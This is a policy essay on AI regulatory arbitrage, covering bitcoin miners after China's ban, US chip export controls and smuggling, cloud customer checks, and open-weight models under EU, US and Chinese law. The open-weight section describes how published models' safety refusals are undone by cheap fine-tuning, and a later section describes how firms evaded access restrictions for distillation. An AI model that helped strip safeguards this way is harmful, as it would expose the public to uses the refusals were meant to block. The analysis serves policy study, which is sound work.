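The AI industry publicly argues for lighter rules by warning that developers will otherwise work somewhere else. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saying it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so moving away wouldn't exempt them. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, mainly because it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. California passed SB 53 the next year, and no major developer is known to have left because of it. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter laws, since SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 would have.

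The national version of the argument is about rivalry with China. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and Abiri quotes OpenAI and Google making similar appeals to international competition. On this view, a country that slows its developers lets another country take the lead, even if no company relocates.

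Abiri replies that such a lead doesn't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety oversight gains a lead of a few months at most. He also argues that rules can help an industry. His example is environmental standards, which didn't destroy carmakers and, in his view, helped create Tesla and BYD. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

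The point about short leads is persuasive, but short leads also limit what a strict rule can achieve alone. If other countries catch up within months, they will have models that the rule doesn't cover. The environmental comparison is weaker, because a car factory is harder to move than a research team and the studies compare rules that had been in force for years. Evidence from finance is a little closer to the case of AI. Ahern cites research in which investment in financial technology rose after countries introduced sandboxes, and suggests that investors welcomed the lower legal risk. This supports Abiri's claim that clarity attracts money, but it doesn't show that strictness does, since sandboxes mostly help companies.

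The EU's AI Act can't have caused Europe's shortage of leading AI developers, because the United States and China were already ahead when the EU adopted it in 2024. Older European privacy laws might have contributed, as might smaller pools of investment and computing power. Nobody has separated these causes, so the shortage doesn't prove that regulation drives developers away. A fairer test would be where new developers choose to train their models now that the European Commission can fine them.

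## Where bitcoin miners and AI data centres go when rules tighten

Developers train AI models on chips in data centres, which are harder to move than a company's registration. Bitcoin miners also need chips and buildings. In 2021, China banned bitcoin mining while hosting more miners than any other country.

### China's mining ban

In May 2021 China's State Council called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and over the next few weeks provincial governments ordered mines to close. Miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. The number of guesses the network makes each second, called the hashrate, shows how much hardware is running. Researchers at Cambridge publish a map of each country's share of the hashrate.

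| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | About 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

These shares make the migration look larger than it was. If every machine in China had stopped in April and none had moved, the American share would still have risen from 17 to 31 per cent, because the same American machines would have made up more of a smaller network.

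The absolute figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) are better evidence of movement. The network's hashrate fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second (EH/s) on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. American hashrate grew from 26 EH/s in June to 71 EH/s the following January. Some of this growth probably came from new machines, so nobody knows how many old ones were moved there.

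Miners had more trouble in Kazakhstan. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021, and then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Cambridge cites research suggesting that China's ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

### Miners who stayed and hid

Cambridge infers miners' locations from mining pools, groups whose members combine their hashrate and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. Cambridge used country data from four pools to estimate the distribution of the whole network. If a miner connects through a relay in another country, the machine appears there on Cambridge's map. The map showed Germany with 3 per cent of the world's hashrate and Ireland with 2 per cent, although Cambridge knew of no significant mines in either.

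Cambridge's map showed almost no bitcoin mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September. Cambridge doubts that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. Its figures imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, so even if all of that growth had been in China, about 14 EH/s of the Chinese total would remain unexplained. Machines elsewhere could have shut down that month, but a likelier explanation is that many Chinese miners had been running all along behind foreign relays. They would then have switched to faster relays in China, because a miner who reports a solution late can lose the reward.

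The initial shutdown was real, though. At its lowest, the network had lost about 70 per cent of its hashrate, more than China's whole share. One-day readings are noisy, but concealment can't explain a drop in the total, because hidden machines still count towards it.

The latest estimate, from the mining company Luxor, puts China at about 14 per cent of the world's hashrate, or 145 EH/s, behind the United States and Russia, according to Bitcoin News. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* dates the estimate to the last quarter of 2025. Luxor also uses data on machine sales and the software the machines run, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Taken at face value, they mean that, with the ban still in force, China's share has fallen by a third since January 2022 while its hashrate has more than tripled, partly because newer machines guess faster.

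China could use only a location rule against bitcoin miners, because they have no customers to cut off. In the comply-leave-evade model, some miners left and paid the cost of moving their machines, M, while others stayed and hid to lower p, the chance of being caught.

### What ties an AI data centre down

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre | Does this make AI harder to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Under 1 megawatt to several hundred | 1,000 megawatts or more at the largest sites | Yes, for large sites |
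| Cost of machines per megawatt | About $1.1 million | About $29 million | Not by itself |
| Building time | Months | Often two years or more | Yes |
| Network | Ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between chips, and fibre to users | Yes |
| Suppliers | Very few, led by Bitmain | Very few, led by Nvidia | Only if a government controls their sales |
| Customers | None | Companies that rent the chips | No, because customers can work remotely |

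The costs assume a mining machine that draws 3.5 kilowatts and sells for $4,000, and an eight-chip AI server that draws 14 kilowatts and sells for $400,000. Prices vary a lot, but not by enough to close the gap between the two.

An AI server worth $400,000 still fits on a pallet, so freight is a much smaller share of its value than it is for a mining machine. This makes AI chips attractive to smugglers, for the reason Lancieri and colleagues gave when they compared cars with drugs.

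When miners or AI companies relocate, delay costs them more than shipping the machines. If a machine has a useful life of five years, a miner who restarts after three months loses 5 per cent of that life, while an AI company that waits two years for a new building loses 40 per cent. But if a suitable building is already empty, an AI company can move its chips almost as easily as a miner can. xAI took only 122 days to open its first large cluster, in Memphis in 2024, because it started with a disused factory.

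Bitcoin miners and AI data centres compete for the same electricity. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a study that found America's hyperscale (very large) data centres used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year for all purposes, including AI. Cambridge put bitcoin's worldwide use at 138 terawatt-hours in 2025. Some miners have moved into AI computing. In November 2025 the mining company IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract to supply it to Microsoft. Such companies mainly offer their grid connections, which cannot be moved abroad.

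Supplier concentration matters only when a government uses it to control where hardware goes. Bitmain, which makes mining machines, is Chinese, but China was content to see the machines leave. The United States, however, wants to decide where Nvidia's chips go.

The largest difference between bitcoin mines and AI data centres is that AI data centres have customers who can use the machines remotely. An AI developer who wants to escape a ban can rent chips that are already in another country and log in from home, while a miner has to move the machines or hide them.

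### Renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Neither rule clearly stopped Chinese developers from renting chips.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, with Nvidia chips, to train a model. That November the newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them, and its customer was INF Tech, a developer in Shanghai.

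Some of the intermediaries are in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies there that had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Renting looks like regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense. The developer gets the computing that the export rule aims to deny it, while the chips stay in a permitted country with a permitted owner. Whether it was always lawful is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the US government's recent assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". (BIS here is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.)

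### Two years of changing American rules

American policy loosened and tightened several times in 2025 and 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

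In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased exports to China itself by having officials consider applications for certain chips on their merits instead of presuming a refusal. At the end of May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters still needed licences everywhere, but it didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop their existing activities.

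The rule on renting out computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

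Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the limit. At typical efficiency, a cluster of that size would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those that train the best models.

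A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit at each of several sites. The rule adds together data centres that share their work over a network, but apparently not separate ones. The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same chips can run a recommender or train a chatbot, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were being used for.

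Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because the bureau thinks these countries carry a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud firm can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than its local competitors.

US export controls on chips apply in any country because the chips depend on American technology, unlike the location and market-access rules that crypto exchanges faced. A data centre in Jakarta is subject to them even if it has no American office or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or make it harder for those countries to buy chips, which is a more direct threat than FATF's grey list.

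The U.S. rule on AI export controls is too new for its effects to show. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia has warned customers against renting chips to China, and that China is expanding its use of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

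### Smuggled chips

Some chips have also reached China illegally. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, and Taiwan has charged nine more people. The table lists the largest cases.

| Case | Size alleged by prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold, of which at least $510 million reached China within weeks |
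| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 entered China |
| California company owner, October 2026 | More than $300 million |

The $2.5 billion figure comes from the Justice Department, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik also reported it. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the October arrest. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives a lower total than the table implies, apparently because it counts the Super Micro case as only $510 million.

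The accused include people inside the industry. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Willy Sun, a broker in the same case, pleaded guilty in November 2026, and a third defendant remains at large in Taiwan. Taiwanese prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in their own case. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes that case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

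Prosecutors have probably caught only a small part of the trade in smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion.

In the crypto cases, the exchange itself pleaded guilty and had a large business to protect, but neither Nvidia nor Super Micro is a defendant in the American server case. An imprisoned broker is easier to replace than an exchange, so convictions may do less to stop the trade unless the manufacturers change how they check buyers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) also reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a diversion inquiry involving the Singapore company Megaspeed.

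### Countries that want the data centres

Several governments compete to host AI computing. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI signed up as an early tenant. The same month, Saudi Arabia created a state-owned AI company, Humain. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia both offer cheap energy, land and public money.

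Abu Dhabi could license Binance on its own, but it needs US approval to fill a data centre with Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries, which makes more licence exemptions available. A Gulf state that wants chips therefore has a reason to police its own data centres, whereas a country that wanted crypto exchanges could attract them with light scrutiny.

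When Singapore limited new data centres, developers built across the water in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 because data centres were using a lot of its scarce land and power, and it resumed them on a small scale in 2022. Existing sites in Singapore kept running, so operators did not have to move machines already in use.

In a growing industry, new construction can quickly change where capacity is located. Suppose the world's AI capacity doubles every year and a country with 20 per cent of it stops all construction. Its share falls to 10 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after three, even though no chips have left the country, so a government that tracks only departures would miss the decline.

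### Has a safety rule moved any computing?

Export controls have moved AI work to other countries, as the rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia show. Power, land and subsidies explain most of the building in Johor and the Gulf, although permission to import chips matters there too. Pollution rules may also have had some effect on where companies build. xAI put gas turbines for its second Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them temporarily without an air permit. The company also needed power fast, so it is hard to tell how much the permit rules mattered.

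There is no documented case of a developer moving a data centre or a training run to escape an AI safety rule. This is weak evidence about whether developers would move, because they have had almost no reason to. The EU's and California's safety duties apply wherever the chips are, so a developer who moves a training run to Abu Dhabi still has the same duties. The mining ban would be a good precedent for a law that forbade certain training runs within a country's borders, but no large country has passed such a law.

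### Customer identification by cloud firms

Compute providers could help enforce rules on AI, roughly as banks help enforce rules on money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure their data centres, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and refuse service to those who break the rules. Only a small number of customers use enough computing to train a frontier model, so the checks could be limited to them.

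Identifying a customer requires its legal name, its ultimate owners, and a stated purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this technically straightforward for a single provider. Finding the real user is harder when a company rents chips and then leases them to someone else, as in the arrangements CBS found. Similarly, BitMEX's bank knew the name on the account but not whose money it was handling.

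In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud firms identify foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models.

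The November 2026 export rule has brought part of this back. Data centres must now investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. The rule is meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals, so an American developer with a reckless training plan would pass the check.

### Reporting large training runs

Biden's order also required American developers to report very large training runs and owners of large computing clusters to report their clusters. It would have required cloud firms to report foreign customers' training runs. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second with fast connections. Reaching it takes about 50,000 H100s, more than 60 times the limit in the new export rule. The order's revocation ended these duties. The EU requires developers to notify it of their largest models, but it doesn't ask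 cloud firms to check.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the information they would need. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and power use and network traffic suggest whether the chips were training a model. Providers can't see what data went into the model, or whether the developer tested it for dangers, without access to the customer's files.

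Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when training runs are rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms are false. Counting chip-hours first would remove most of the false alarms, since few other jobs are as large as training runs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

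Electricity use is a coarser sign. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about one megawatt, including cooling, which is easy to overlook. Cambridge reports that underground bitcoin miners in China used small, scattered sites and off-grid power to avoid detection. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts can't be hidden this way, but its electricity use alone doesn't show whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

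Chips that counted their own operations would give a regulator a more reliable figure to check. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough were in use.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would address smuggling more directly. In one version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Southern China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is not in China, provided nobody has extracted the secret key that identifies it.

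The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require such checks on exported chips, but it also allows weaker ones. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The department would have a year to impose the requirement.

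The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though Foster has no written confirmation. Three security companies also vouched for the technology in a letter to congressional leaders, but they develop it and would profit from the law.

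Senators moved in July to put the bill and two other export measures into the annual defence bill. China objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of these measures is law yet.

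A location check doesn't stop people from renting chips remotely. A chip in Johor can pass every check while a developer in Shanghai uses it. The government needs customer identification to address remote renting.

### Would customers go elsewhere?

The usual objection to all three measures is that customers would change provider or country. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several others, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Location checks might also put buyers off American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking features, which Nvidia denied.

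Changing provider is harder for a large AI developer than changing exchange was for a crypto trader. A trader can open an account in minutes, but few companies have tens of thousands of connected chips to rent, and those that do often commit them years ahead. Small customers have many more providers to choose from, but they are also less likely to be training a dangerous model.

Whether a developer can avoid a rule by moving to another country depends on which government made it. If the EU alone required its cloud firms to identify customers, a developer who disliked the checks could rent computing power in Virginia and still sell to Europeans. If the United States attached the same requirement to Nvidia's chips, the developer would face the checks in nearly every country with good data centres. The main alternative would be Chinese chips, which are less powerful and in short supply. The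 objection that developers will move abroad is therefore strong against rules from most governments but fairly weak against American rules, at least while Nvidia keeps its lead.

So far the United States has used this reach against China and not for safety. It has also changed its rules often. The worldwide licensing system of January 2025 lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it, less time than it takes to build a large data centre. A company planning a data centre in Johor now has to guess which American rule will apply when it opens.

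## Open-weight models and national rules

Controls on chips and data centres work while a developer is using that hardware to train or run a model. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Most leading American developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to it. Open-weight publishers let anyone download it. Few of them also release their training data and code, which many people consider necessary for a truly open-source model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

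### What publication does to a rule

A developer that sells access to a model can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for every user, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A developer can't switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded, even if a government orders it to.

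Even a model's publisher can't withdraw it once others have downloaded it. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other users posted copies, and the model remained easy to find.

Publishing a model's weights also gives users control over its safeguards. A developer usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and may run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. The published weights don't include those filters, and a user can undo the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of obedient answers. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200, and the model then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report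 with the House committee on China, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for the far larger models of 2026.

The remaining physical limit is hardware. Smaller models run on a laptop, but a model with a trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese model Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. That just fits on a server with eight H100 chips. Such a server costs about $400,000 to buy, or $20 an hour to rent at $2.50 per chip. Eight chips are about 1 per cent of the limit in the American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so that rule would rarely apply to someone who only runs a model.

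### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act gives open models lighter duties because lawmakers thought that such models help research and that publishing the weights already makes them fairly transparent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the exemption, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

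| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

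The third row matters most for regulatory arbitrage because a foreign publisher of a smaller open model does not need to have anyone in the EU whom the Commission could hold accountable.

A model qualifies only if its publisher lets anyone use, change and share it without paying. A licence fails if it permits only research or requires large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require that of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama doesn't qualify even though Meta calls it open source. The House Homeland Security Committee says some recent Chinese licences also make large commercial users negotiate, so those would fail too. The Commission does accept narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

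Models with systemic risk lose the exemption, and the law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. V3, the model underlying R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took only about 3.3 × 10^24, based on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions, so the model probably qualifies for the exemption. Because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet even the copyright and data duties.

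Above the threshold, an open publisher has the same duties as a closed one but fewer ways to carry them out after release. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI can shut down. A recall order against an open publisher could take down the official download and warn businesses to stop using the model, but private copies would keep working.

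### Who answers for a modified model

A person who modifies a model can become its provider, the party with legal duties for it. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider if the change significantly alters the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the computation used in the original training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

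Reaching that line on rented H100s would cost about $6 million at typical efficiency, while removing the safeguards costs perhaps a thousandth as much. A person who retrains a model to help with cyberattacks would therefore fall far below the line, while a company that spent $10 million teaching the model Finnish might cross it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as the test itself and tells developers that most modifications fall outside it, although the Commission could argue that stripping the safeguards changes the systemic risk, since the computation figure is only indicative.

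The original publisher may be responsible for small modifications that others make. The guidelines partly justify the one-third rule on the grounds that a publisher can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will alter the risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones, and anyone who publishes weights knows that people will remove the refusals. On this reading, a publisher has to assess the model before release as if it had no safeguards. The Commission has not yet tested this reading in a case.

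Governments can also punish the person who misuses a model, and most outside the EU rely on this. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied concern what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Open release doesn't change these laws, but it can make them harder to enforce because the developer no longer has usage records that could help police find the offender.

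### Open weights in American and Chinese law

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so a developer that publishes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must produce the same report as a company that sells access to one. SB 1047, which was vetoed, went further and required developers to be able to shut a model down. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article in an AI newsletter, called this a problem for open-weight models, which people can modify and run anywhere. Before the bill reached the governor, its sponsor limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls.

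The California threshold, which New York shares, leaves out both DeepSeek's V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models as a way to spread American technology.

China has also encouraged open-weight models, but it is now considering whether to keep the best ones within the country. Its rules on generative AI cover only services to the public, so someone who only posts weights seems to have few duties under them. A company that builds a public chatbot from those weights may have to register it.

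In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to models through an API, where customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

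Officials were earlier considering a similar distinction for open models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a proposal to stop foreigners from downloading the most advanced weights while letting them use the same models online. Chinese legal experts have suggested three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and either no public release or domestic use only for the most sensitive.

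The EU regulates open models because they might endanger the public, whereas China's proposals aim mainly to keep valuable technology from rivals. Either motive could lead a government to block downloads. China's proposals would do more to limit the worldwide supply of open models, because so many of the best ones are Chinese.

### Meta's licence border around the EU

Meta used its licence to keep some models out of the EU. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it gave people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there no rights to the two models that handle images. Every Llama 4 model released in April 2025 could handle images, so the same clause applied to the whole release. *Innovation Can't Win* links the restriction to European privacy law.

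Regional restrictions in a model's licence are easy to evade. Hugging Face lets publishers block requests from EU internet addresses, and Meta did this for its Llama 3.2 image models. But other users posted copies on the same site without the block, so people in the EU could download the models without hiding their location. There is no public count of how many did. The restriction probably had more effect on large companies, which have lawyers and wouldn't want to build a product on a model they had no right to use.

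Meta's clause still let Europeans use finished products that contained the models. A company in Texas could therefore build a service on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, while a company in Paris couldn't. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that brings a model into the EU becomes its provider only if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, including products meant for it. Otherwise, the developer remains responsible. Because the clause permits such products, Meta seems to remain responsible.

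This makes the clause an unusual case of regulatory arbitrage. Binance helped its most valuable American customers get round its block, but there is no sign that Meta helped Europeans get round its licence. Meta had little to gain from that, since it gave the models away. It gave up some European developers but kept its European customers for Facebook and Instagram.

Meta has since stopped openly releasing its leading models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called open source "the path forward" in July 2024. A year later, citing safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, came without downloadable weights. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Chinese competitors had been learning from Meta's published work for free. European rules are unlikely to be the main reason for the change, because Meta could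 have kept publishing outside Europe.

### China's lead

Chinese developers now publish most of the strongest open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other family. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 was three to six months behind the American frontier. Fortune (2026) put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out that February and March.

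American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. The House Homeland Security Committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace, and argues that models will be harder to remove because a company can rename one and build it into other products. The comparison is stronger on the difficulty of tracing the technology than on the cost of replacing it. Replacing a model can take months of work, according to the committee, but it doesn't involve replacing physical equipment.

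In some areas the gap with American models is very small. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist that restricts what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

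### Training on American models' answers

American officials attribute much of the Chinese progress to distillation, or training on another model's outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the practice as the core of the companies' strategy and says that they took billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges.

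OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and their terms restrict using outputs to build competitors. The agencies say the companies got around these restrictions by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk and by using "transfer stations", intermediaries that resell access and hide the user's identity. They say the companies also used software that switched to another route when a developer blocked one. BitMEX's American traders similarly reached a service that officially excluded them, but BitMEX wanted their business, while the American AI developers want to keep these customers out. The agencies advise the developers to share information and subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected violators.

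The dates in the accusation are inconsistent. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1 and given the wrong end date. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it makes the list poor evidence of how the company built the original R1.

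In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said the charge lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can collect answers from an American model as soon as it is available and add them late in its own model's training.

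Chinese officials took a softer line in private that month, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. They told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against outright theft, but made no firm commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities to industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a Qwen model.

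Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

The published figures are consistent with either view. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 5 billion tokens of answers from American models would be only 0.03 per cent of the total. But DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for a later stage that taught R1 to reason and to answer well. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, that stage used 4 billion tokens, and answers from American models could in principle have made up most of them.

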